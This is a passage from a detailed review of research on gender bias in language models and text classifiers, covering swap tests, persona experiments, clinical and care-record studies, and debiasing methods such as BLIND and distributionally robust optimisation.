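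A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers tried activation patching. While the model processed a tentative request, they replaced its internal numbers at one layer with those from the matching direct request, then measured how much its predictions for the next word changed. Replacements in the early layers had the largest effect.

This shows that the differences between the two requests affect the output, but the requests differ in length and content as well as style. A useful control would be to swap numbers between two tentative versions of the same request. If that changed the predictions nearly as much, tentativeness would explain little of the effect.

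Van Koevering and Field's two conclusions about names and phrasing are hard to reconcile. They write that the model encodes both "in the same representational space", which suggests a shared mechanism, but also that the two are in "largely orthogonal subspaces". Orthogonal means at right angles, so changing one signal would leave the other unchanged.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weak, because two signals can be easiest to detect at the same layer without having anything else in common. There is somewhat better evidence that the signals are separate, since the phrasing probe was about equally accurate for requests with women's names (0.978) and men's names (0.976), and names did not change the effect of phrasing on the replies. A more direct test would use the phrasing probe to predict the gender of the name. If it did no better than chance, that would mean the probe detects style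 rather than gender.

In another test, the researchers added the probe's tentative direction to the model's internal numbers as it wrote. Adding a moderate amount produced text full of hedges and expressions of uncertainty. This again suggests that the probe had found a representation of tentative style, but it doesn't show that the model inferred the user's gender.

### How differently do men and women phrase things?

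If men and women use similar phrasing, even a large effect of phrasing on chatbot replies would create only a small gap between the replies they get. The idea that women speak more tentatively than men goes back to the linguist Robin Lakoff, whose claims in the 1970s were largely speculative. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 later studies with 3,502 participants. It measured differences in $d$, the gap between the averages for women and men divided by the standard deviation.

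Women used more tentative language than men overall ($d$ = 0.23). The difference was 0.15 for hedges, 0.23 for tag questions and 0.38 for intensifiers such as "so" and "really". If hedging follows a bell curve in each group, someone who guessed a speaker's gender from hedges alone would be right about 53% of the time.

The overall figure fell to 0.15 when Leaper and Robnett left out the most extreme 10% of samples. The figure was 0.28 in laboratory studies and 0.09 elsewhere, but many of the laboratory studies used students, so it is hard to tell whether the setting or the participants' age mattered. Every study observed people talking face to face, so the results may not apply to requests typed into a chatbot.

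Evidence on whether women write more tentatively than men is mixed and depends on the topic. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes experiments in which people wrote emails. Women were tentative about stereotypically masculine topics such as changing a tyre, especially when they believed the reader was a man, but women and men did not differ on neutral topics such as recommending a restaurant. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) describes an argument that women hedge more because of the topics they tend to discuss.

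There is little sign that women hedge more than men in formal writing. In *Voices of Her* (2023), abstracts of AI papers averaged a score of 1.72 for tentative words overall, and those by women averaged between 1.68 and 1.75, depending on how the researchers defined a paper by women. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 academic articles in which women hedged more than men, but not significantly.

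These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the effect of phrasing would contribute to a gender gap. Suppose 20% of men's requests are tentative enough to get the simpler letter. With a $d$ of 0.23, about 27% of women's requests would be. If a tentative request lowers the grade level of a job application by 0.45, as in the name experiment, the average gap between women's and men's applications is

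$$(0.27-0.20)\times 0.45\approx 0.03$$

of a school grade. The gap could be larger if women phrase requests to chatbots much more tentatively than men do, but the rewritten requests exaggerate at least some of the features. Tag questions occur in under 1% of real prompts, while the tentative email requests contained about one for every two requests.

The results may also depend on the models tested. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the other three were small even when GPT-4 was current. Newer models may be better at judging the tone a document needs, whatever the tone of the request, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them.

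### Programming requests by men and women

Studies of prompts that men and women wrote themselves avoid the problems of rewriting. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 746 programming prompts by 15 men and 13 women. The women used more hedges and personal pronouns, and their most common two-word phrase was "can you". But both groups usually preferred indirect requests, and gender was hard to predict. A classifier tested on prompts from people outside its training data was right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "man".

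The researchers then asked 59 people to solve two programming tasks with a language model of their choice. Of the submitted solutions, 38.5% of the women's and 43.1% of the men's passed automatic tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 39 solutions by women and 58 by men, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

Eleven language models also reviewed the solutions without being given the participants' gender. They approved 70.6% of the women's and 62.9% of the men's (P ≈ 0.008). Janzen and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of women, though the approvals also suggest that the models missed more faults in women's code. Since only 38.5% of the women's solutions passed the tests, the models must have approved failing code in at least 32% of their verdicts on women's work, compared with at least 20% for men. A lenient review may help someone get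 code accepted, but it leaves them with mistakes to find later.

The P value is probably too low, because it treats 1,067 verdicts on 97 solutions as independent. As with the enISEAR labels, verdicts on the same solution probably tend to agree. With eleven reviewers per solution, a correlation of only about 0.09 between their verdicts would make the difference statistically insignificant.

In a separate experiment, Janzen and colleagues wrote prompts with stereotypically masculine or feminine wording. For every kind of prompt, between 54% and 57% of the programs passed the tests. The feminine wording produced longer code that scored higher for maintainability. But those prompts also asked for comments and used words such as "maintainable" and "well-documented", so the models may just have been following instructions.

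### Medical research with ChatGPT

In *Gender Differences in the Use of ChatGPT as Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Mashburn, Weuthen and colleagues (2025) had 17 women and 10 men, all medical students or doctors, use GPT-4 to research cases of work-related illness. Participants could not paste the questions into the chat, so they had to write their own prompts. The researchers found no significant gender differences in prompt style. If anything, the women used "please" and personal pronouns less often than the men, the opposite of the assumption behind the tentative rewrites.

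According to the abstract, women's prompts led to more confabulations, meaning false statements that sound plausible. The averages were 6.0 for women and 4.0 for men, but the P value was 0.45, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. In two of the three cases, women also sent more messages on average, which would give the model more opportunities to make mistakes, though this difference was not significant either. Confabulations led to a similar number of wrong answers on average, 2.4 for women and 2.6 for men.

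### When an earlier conversation changes the answer

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various language models. They followed each conversation with a question about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politics or a suitable salary, worded the same for every user. They then compared the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by users' self-reported gender.

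The answers differed between men and women, but not always to women's disadvantage. Both models were less likely to tell women that they were eligible for benefits, although eligibility did not depend on gender. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women and was more likely to give them legal answers in their favour. The salary differences were small, and the largest between any of the demographic groups was a little over $400.

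Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. If women are less likely to be told they qualify for a benefit, there will be more mistakes about women who do qualify but fewer about women who don't. The researchers also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model's answers were most uncertain, which makes differences easier to detect, but they may be smaller for ordinary questions.

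The effects may have little to do with how people write. Some users may have stated their gender during the conversation, and Kearney and colleagues did not separate style from topic. PRISM participants often discussed their values or a controversial subject, so men and women may have discussed different topics. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared conversations from the same dataset against names and explicit statements of identity, but it also did not control for what the messages said.

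*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) separated the effect of topic from that of group by comparing the answers given to pairs of PRISM users from the same or different groups who had discussed the same or different topics. For Gemma, Llama and Qwen, answers consistently differed more when the two users had discussed different topics. A model could therefore give men and women different answers because of what they had discussed earlier, even if it ignored how they phrased things.

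## When gender is stated: personas, pronouns and patient records

Real users differ in gender, phrasing and topic all at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in a chatbot's answers. In a swap test, the researcher gives the model two versions of one text that differ only in the stated gender and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ consistently, the model must be responding to the stated gender.

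But every text appears once as a man's and once as a woman's, so the test can't detect errors that arise because men and women write differently.

### Sentence templates and personas

An early large swap test changed the gender of the people a sentence mentions rather than its author. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built 8,640 short sentences from eleven templates, including pairs such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "dad". They ran the sentences through 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets.

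For each emotion, at least about three quarters of the systems consistently scored one gender higher. The average differences were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining systems' scores also changed with gender. For anger, they changed by about 0.04 in each direction, more than the "biased" systems' scores did, but the changes cancelled out on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state that they did not examine accuracy on texts by different genders.

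A researcher can state a gender to a language model by giving it a persona. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 to take the role of a man or a woman, then described an event and asked for the main emotion the model would feel. The 7,586 events came from ISEAR, an international survey in which about 3,000 people described situations that had made them feel one of seven emotions, the same seven that enISEAR later used.

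The team used three wordings of the persona instruction and kept 212,936 one-word answers. Some of the largest differences were:

| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

All five models showed the same general pattern to different degrees. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral 7B had the smallest differences. When the models answered "anger" as a man, they also did so as a woman in 53% of cases.

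The design probably exaggerates the effect. One instruction told the model to stay "true to the characteristics and attributes of this role", which encourages stereotypes. The models also had to name a single emotion, so a model that rates anger slightly above sadness when playing a man, and slightly below it when playing a woman, gives two different answers even though its estimates hardly differ.

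Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B's answers with the emotions people had reported. The model recognised 93% of the events that had caused anger when given a male persona, but only 49% when given a female one. With the female persona, it answered "sadness" so often that only 46% of those answers were right, compared with 85% with the male persona. One woman had reported feeling angry after a serious argument with someone dear to her. Llama 2 7B answered "anger" with a male persona and "sadness" with a female one.

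ISEAR can show that a model is wrong about particular events, but not whether men get angry more often, because the survey asked people for an example of each emotion. It is unclear from the paper whether the team scored each persona on everyone's events or only on events reported by that gender. If they used only that gender's events, the figures would mix the effect of the persona with differences between men's and women's descriptions.

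These results are also hard to combine with the TalkLife gap, which disadvantaged men. The most striking mistake in the persona experiment, sadness in place of anger, would not have counted as an error in the TalkLife test.

### Care records with the gender changed

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied a swap test to real documents in which social workers for a London local authority described the needs of older people receiving care. Rickman had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation of each description, then produce a second version with the gender changed. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "her one-bedroom flat" became "his one-bedroom flat".

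Rickman excluded notes that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences differed in length. This left 617 pairs. Llama 3, Gemma and two older models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Rickman then counted words related to four themes:

| Theme | Gemma, woman | Gemma, man | Llama 3, woman | Llama 3, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
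| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's first three differences were significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma also used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries of the same note, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was independent "despite her limitations".

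Gemma mostly left out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the four models had added one missing from the original. Local authorities allocate care by need, so a summary that plays down a woman's problems could mean she gets less help or waits longer for it.

Llama 3's result is fairly informative for a negative one. If each word is treated as an independent observation, a difference of up to about 3% in physical-health words could have been missed by chance, less than Gemma's 5%. But Llama 3 had rewritten all the notes, which could have made them easier for it to summarise consistently.

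Rickman's standard is counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to give the same output if the person's gender were different and everything else stayed the same. For a care record, this means keeping the same note, but the social worker might have written a different one if Mrs Smith had been a man. Suppose social workers tend to understate women's pain. The test includes each understated note twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, so it finds no difference, even though summaries of the real notes would understate women's pain more often.

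Newer models also respond to stated gender. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for persuasive messages to recipients such as "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". They then used GPT-4o to compare the style of each pair. Messages to women tended to be more affectionate and polite, and messages to men more direct. The overall difference was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1.

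GPT-4o could sometimes identify the recipient's gender from words such as "bro", which may have influenced its scores. In contrast to these results, sign-off names added to requests for emails and job applications had no measurable effect. The recipient's gender may be more relevant to a persuasive message than the sender's is to a cover letter.

### When the text leaves sex out

A model might respond to gender even when nobody states it, if it guesses gender from the rest of the text. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested how models guess a patient's sex. They wrote 50 case descriptions that did not state the patient's sex and in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models had to answer "male" or "female", ten times for each case. In a second experiment, the models could also abstain.

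| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 80% |

These figures are for a temperature of 0.5, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Other temperatures gave almost the same results.

Tsintsiper and colleagues treat each model's 500 answers as independent and conclude that every model was significantly skewed. But if a model gives the same answer all ten times, the experiment has only 50 independent observations. The margin of error is then about 14 percentage points instead of 4, and only GPT-4o mini's result clearly differs from an even split.

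The answers depended strongly on the medical specialty. All four models called every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that differences in illness rates between men and women can't explain this, because depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men.

However, the most accurate way to guess a patient's sex is to always name the more likely one. If two thirds of patients are women, always answering "female" is right 67% of the time, while answering "female" for a random two thirds of them is right only 56% of the time. The uniform answers could therefore come from sensible guessing. There were also only 50 cases for 44 specialties, so most specialties must have had only one.

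The abstention results are more relevant to gender-blind systems, which don't have to guess the patient's sex. DeepSeek still named a sex in 42% of its answers, so it sometimes inferred one from neutral text. This doesn't show that such a guess affects a diagnosis when the model isn't asked to make one.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes where three open-weight models represent gender internally. When the researchers replaced this information by activation patching, the method that Van Koevering and Field used on phrasing, the models' predictions changed, including their predictions of a patient's risk of depression. A model that infers gender from a neutral text could therefore act on its guess, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

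In a third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these differences must come from randomness, because GPT-4o mini's lists overlapped much less at higher temperatures. The researchers report no comparison between two sets of lists for the same sex, so the effect of sex remains unknown.

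### Changing gender, tone and format separately

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared the effect of gender with the effects of other changes that should not matter medically. A model rewrote each of 50 questions from cancer patients and 50 health questions from Reddit in four ways: with the gender swapped, with the gender removed, in uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") and in expressive language ("wow", "really"). To test changes in format, they turned each of another 100 medical cases into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, and then into a summary of that conversation.

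Four models and 36 medical students answered three questions about each version. Should the patient manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive a test, referral or other medical resource? The figures below are the percentage of patient questions on which most of the students and most of the models agreed, averaged over the two sources:

| Version | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
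|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 76 | 60 |
| Gender swapped | 47 | 66 | 64 |
| Gender removed | 43 | 74 | 72 |
| Uncertain language | 58 | 82 | 62 |
| Expressive language | 89 | 92 | 91 |

Removing gender did not significantly change agreement on any question in either source. Swapping gender had one significant effect, lowering agreement about visits for cancer patients from 82% to 66%. Expressive language had much larger effects than either change.

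When given summaries instead of the original cases, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and medical resources about 20% less often, while the models' average answers hardly changed. The instruction for writing the summaries included an example that referred only to "the patient", so some summaries may have omitted the patient's gender along with medical details.

The researchers conclude that gender and style affect models more than they affect people. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original predict the answers to the changed version. But this measure can't be high for a model or person that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that answers "yes" in 95% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.20. A person who answers "yes" in half of cases and changes 15% of the answers, equally often in each direction,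 scores 0.27 and so appears more stable.

The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral. For cancer patients, expressive language raised agreement about tests and referrals from 68% to 98%. Since the models already recommended these for nearly every cancer patient, most of that change must have come from the students. The claim that people are less sensitive to style is therefore doubtful, and the evidence about gender has the same weakness.

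An earlier paper by the same group, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), has a better control. The researchers gave four models the original messages again to measure how often the advice changed by chance, then subtracted that rate from the rate for each edit. Swapping the gender changed the advice about managing at home in an additional 7.8% of cases and removing it in 7.4%, compared with 7.0% for typos, 6.4% for extra spaces and 12.9% for expressive language.

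Most of the apparent effect of gender could therefore be a reaction to any edit at all. A swap test needs a control of this kind, such as a version with a typo, before a researcher can attribute a changed answer to gender. The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes in advice need not favour either gender.

*The Medium is the Message* also reports an error gap that a swap test would not find. After the researchers added extra spaces to the messages, an edit unrelated to gender, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients, judged against doctors' answers. A swap test changes only the gender in a message, but here the messages about men and women also differed in other ways.

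In another analysis, the researchers removed the signs of gender, asked each model to guess the patient's gender and compared the advice given to the two guessed groups. The advice again differed. The models may have treated patients according to their guessed gender. The guesses may also have sorted the messages by topic or style, which affected the advice directly. Software that infers an author's gender from the writing can create a gap in the same way.

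### Two detectors and two audits

A swap test and a comparison of error rates can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. Detector A, like the earlier one, checks only for sad words, which women use in more of their sad posts than men do. Every post states its author's gender, but detector A does not use that information.

Detector B uses the same rule for women, but for men it also accepts the word "tired". 10% of men's sad posts and 10% of women's contain "tired" but no sad word.

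One auditor compares the detector's results on a set of posts, half written by men and half by women. Another gives the detector each of the same posts twice, once stating that the author is a man and once that the author is a woman.

| Share of sad posts found | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts by women | 70% | 70% |
| Real posts by men | 60% | 70% |
| All posts, with the author stated as a woman | 65% | 65% |
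| All posts, with the author stated as a man | 65% | 75% |

Detector A passes every swap test because changing the stated gender never changes its answer. The test can't reveal the detector's error gap because it averages over the same mixture of posts before and after the swap.

Detector B misses 30% of sad posts for both genders, and its false alarm rates can be equal too. If 10% of women's other posts and 6% of men's contain a sad word, and another 4% of men's contain only "tired", it wrongly flags 10% of each gender's other posts. Comparing error rates then reveals no gap. Yet if a man and a woman both write "So tired today" when they are sad, the detector flags only the man's post.

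Let $M_g(h)$ be the share of sad posts by gender $g$ that a detector misses when the stated gender is $h$, with $m$ for men and $w$ for women. The error gap has two parts:

$$M_m(m)-M_w(w)=\big[M_m(m)-M_m(w)\big]+\big[M_m(w)-M_w(w)\big].$$

The first part is the effect of changing the stated gender on men's posts. The second is the difference between men's and women's posts when the stated gender stays the same. In percentage points, the parts add up to $0+10=10$ for detector A and $-10+10=0$ for detector B. A swap test measures only effects like the first part, and a comparison of error rates measures only the total.

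Researchers could measure both parts with texts whose authors' genders and correct labels are known. ISEAR would be suitable because it records each person's gender and the emotion they reported. Scoring a model separately on men's and women's events under each persona would give all four error rates.

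## Reducing the gap with and without gender labels

A company that runs a mood detector or a review tool often has no record of people's gender, unlike the researchers who compiled ISEAR. It can still change how it trains its model, for instance by giving some examples more weight than others without knowing who wrote them. If it has gender labels, it can also use them in training or give them to the model as an input, which carries its own risks.

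### BLIND: less weight for predictable examples

Orgad and Belinkov designed BLIND for developers who lack demographic records. It trains two models at once. The main model does the task, such as matching a biography to an occupation. It uses a language model such as BERT to turn the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer to predict a label from those numbers. The second model, called the success detector, uses the same numbers to predict whether the main model's answer will be right. The success detector is not given the correct occupation or the person's gender.

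If such a simple detector can predict the result, the text probably contains a shortcut, a cue that works without the rest of the text. The word "husband" in a nurse's biography could be one. BLIND gives these examples less weight, so the main model gains less from learning the cue.

Let $p_y$ be the probability that the main model gives to the correct label. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the detector gives to what actually happened, whether success or failure. The main model's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for one example is

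$$-(1-p_s)^{\gamma}\log p_y.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the method, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary training. With $\gamma=2$, three biographies might count like this:

| Main model's answer | $p_y$ | $p_s$ | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as the detector predicted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, though the detector predicted success | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.789 |
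| Wrong, as the detector predicted | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.064 |

A predictable mistake counts for only a twelfth as much as a surprising one, which could be a serious drawback for emotion detection. Suppose an emotion detector regularly misses short, flat posts, and men write more of them. The success detector could learn to predict those misses, and BLIND would then reduce the weight of the posts that cause the gap.

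In the test on biographies, the detector correctly predicted success for 95% of the texts that the main model classified correctly, but correctly predicted failure for only 33% of those it got wrong. BLIND therefore worked mostly by reducing the weight of examples the model already classified correctly. The detector was right about 85% of the time, hardly better than the 83% it would have achieved by always predicting success.

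### Results on biographies and tweets

These results are all for BERT on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. The gap is the typical difference (root mean square) between the true positive rates for men and women across occupations, in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| BLIND | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| Same loss, with a detector trained on gender labels | 83.4% | 12.2 |
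| Ordinary, with names and gender words deleted | 86.3% | 12.3 |
| BLIND, with names and gender words deleted | 84.4% | 13.2 |

BLIND lowered accuracy by almost four points and did not shrink the gap, but it improved two other measures. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.81 to 0.69, so the errors followed stereotypes less consistently. A measure of whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for men and women improved by 30%. With DeBERTa, a related language model, the gap fell by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

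Deleting the gender words reduced the gap more, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the developer must know in advance that gender is the problem. On these shortened biographies, which come closest to gender-blind conditions, adding BLIND lowered accuracy and widened the gap slightly, though not significantly.

The sentiment test concerned dialect, not gender. Orgad and Belinkov skewed the training data so that 70% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 70% of the sad ones were in mainstream US English, which made dialect a useful shortcut. BLIND narrowed the gap from 26.7 points to 24.0 and lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 76.1%. With dialect labels, the same loss narrowed the gap to 12.4 points at practically the same accuracy.

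A developer without gender labels also can't tell when to stop strengthening the debiasing. Orgad and Belinkov chose the strongest setting that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy, so the accuracy lost on biographies is close to the most their rule allowed. The rule limits the lost accuracy but doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. They recommend collecting a small validation set with demographic labels to check the result.

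### Training for the worst-served examples

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that contributes a tenth of the texts has only a tenth of the influence. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a different goal, called distributionally robust optimisation. It considers every way of reweighting the examples within a set limit, finds the one that gives the highest average loss, and trains the model to reduce that loss. In practice, the developer chooses a threshold $\eta$ and minimises the average of

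$$\max(0,\ell-\eta)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. With a threshold of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. The model can ignore the first, while the third counts 25 times as much as the second.

The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, or even what the groups are. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if every group makes up at least a known share of the data, the limit can be set so that the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's average loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's loss. The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, but it can be far above the actual losses when they vary widely within groups.

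In text, gender is usually only loosely linked to which examples a model gets wrong. For instance, the detector that misses 300 of 1,000 sad posts by women and 400 of 1,000 by men has a clear gender gap, but men wrote only 57% of the missed posts. Nearly half the posts that a method concentrating on these errors works with would therefore be women's. If the detector missed 50 of the women's posts and 600 of the men's, men would have written 92% of the missed posts, and the hard examples would be almost the same as men's posts.

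The method could still help in the first case. If the model learned to recognise half of each gender's missed posts, the miss rates would fall to 15% for women and 20% for men, and the gap would halve. But if it learned to recognise two thirds of the women's missed posts and one third of the men's, the miss rates would be 10% and 27%, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 17.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion in the two dialects. They trained simple word-prediction models and had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets with the models' help. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, median satisfaction with tweets in African American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Results for the other dialect fell slightly. This case favours the method because the dialects differ in vocabulary,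 so extra weight on the scarcer one teaches the model words it would otherwise learn less well.

Hard examples need not come from any particular demographic group. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) tested software that identifies who wrote a comment. Gender, age and native language did not affect the error rate, and most errors occurred when people wrote in a way unusual for them. Wrong or uninformative labels also produce high losses. The TalkLife post about crunchy leaves would keep a high loss however long the model trained, and this method would keep increasing its weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data weaken the guarantee, and they consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

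### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting is most promising when one group's texts are scarce or a model relies on a shortcut, and much less promising when one gender writes less explicitly. Thelwall's classifiers predicted men's hotel ratings less accurately than women's even when trained only on men's reviews, which amounts to giving women's reviews a weight of zero.

Some texts do not contain enough information to identify the writer's emotion. Suppose 60 of 100 people who post "going for a coffee" feel happy and 40 feel lonely. A model that receives only those words must give all 100 the same label, so it will be wrong about at least 40 of them. Giving the lonely posts more weight can change the label to lonely, but then the model is wrong about the other 60. If men write more such posts, only additional information would help, such as a mood tag, the person's earlier posts or the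 answer to a follow-up question.

### Using profiles in place of gender labels

A more recent method tries to remove personal information from a model without a list of who is male or female. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the "About Me" text in the answerers' profiles. The researchers used BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to turn both texts into lists of numbers. They looked for directions (weighted combinations of the numbers) in which the answers varied most closely with the profiles, and deleted 50 of them. They then trained a small classifier on the rest to predict whether an answer was helpful.

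For comparison, they deleted random directions, or directions linked to gender labels that they had inferred from display names. These are the gaps between men and women in percentage points, averaged over the three models:

| Community | No deletion | Random | Gender labels | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| SuperUser | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
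| English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

The profile method halved the small gap in Mathematics but hardly changed the two large ones. On SuperUser, deleting random directions worked almost as well. The profile method also lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points, which is a lot for classifiers that were right only 54% to 59% of the time when guessing would give 50%. The method worked much better for other attributes, such as country and reputation.

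If the classifiers had relied on a simple gender signal in the answers, using the gender labels to delete it should have narrowed the gap. It did not, so the large gaps on SuperUser and English probably had another cause, although errors in the name-based labels may have hidden part of the effect.

Nobody appears to have tested BLIND or distributionally robust optimisation on gender gaps in the strongest current language models. A company that rents access to such a model usually can't change how the model was trained, but it can change the instructions or train its own classifier on the model's output.

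### Giving the model gender

The opposite approach is to let the system use gender. *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015) trained separate classifiers on men's and women's reviews from Trustpilot, a company-review site, and compared them with classifiers trained on an equal mixture of both. Across five countries, the average F1 score rose from 61.92 to 62.16 for sentiment and from 55.95 to 56.43 for topic. For sentiment, only the Danish improvement was statistically significant, and the French and British scores fell slightly.

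Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, returned to the same reviews with a multilingual version of BERT. Before teaching it the sentiment task, they gave it extra training on Trustpilot reviews, either with or without the additional task of predicting the writer's gender. These are the average F1 scores for sentiment:

| Extra training | Women's reviews | Men's reviews |
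|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Reviews only | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| Reviews and gender prediction | 69.4 | 67.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from training on more reviews, which requires no gender labels. Women's reviews scored higher in all five countries however the model was trained, so the gap that Thelwall found with simpler classifiers also appears with BERT.

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2021) reported a larger gain from supplying gender as an input. In *Using Gender- and Polarity-Informed Models to Investigate Bias*, they classified Norwegian book reviews by professional critics as positive or negative. Adding the gender of the book's author raised the F1 score from 80.66 to 84.21. Adding the critic's gender instead raised it to 82.33, and adding both raised it to 82.92. The test set had only 126 reviews, so the best model got about four or five more reviews right.

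In these data, female critics gave books by women more negative than positive reviews, while the other three combinations of critic and author gender leaned positive. Touileb and colleagues take the gain as confirmation that the ratings are biased and that the classifier learned the pattern. But the gender inputs helped most with female critics' positive reviews of books by women. A classifier that had only learned to associate that combination with negative reviews should have misclassified more of these, so this explanation seems incomplete.

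Even so, a gender input could raise accuracy and still treat people unequally. Suppose the words of a lukewarm review favour "positive" by 1.2 to 1, and the odds of a positive review are 1.1 to 1 for books by men and 0.8 to 1 for books by women. Multiplying these gives combined odds of 1.32 to 1 for a man's book and 0.96 to 1 for a woman's, so the classifier would label the same review positive if the author were a man but negative if the author were a woman. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but its label for a review of a woman's book depends partly on how other women's books were reviewed.

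A gender input can also make predictions worse for some of the people who provide it. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) added sex and age group to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. The overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. The model added a fixed amount for each sex and each age group, so it could not represent an effect of sex that changes with age. The groups were small, and the increase for young men corresponds to one or two people.

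Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using such information. Each group should get more accurate predictions than it would from a model without the information, and no group should do better by reporting a different identity. For a mood detector, the second condition means that labeling men's posts "woman" must not reduce the errors on them.

Two studies of readers' demographics suggest that adding demographic information does not always help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can reduce a language model's agreement with human annotators. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) trains a hate-speech classifier on text alone, then adds a component that learns demographic corrections mainly where the text is ambiguous. If this design used authors' demographics instead, it would leave predictions on clear texts largely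 unchanged, but it would adjust predictions on ambiguous texts, where a stereotype would have the most influence.

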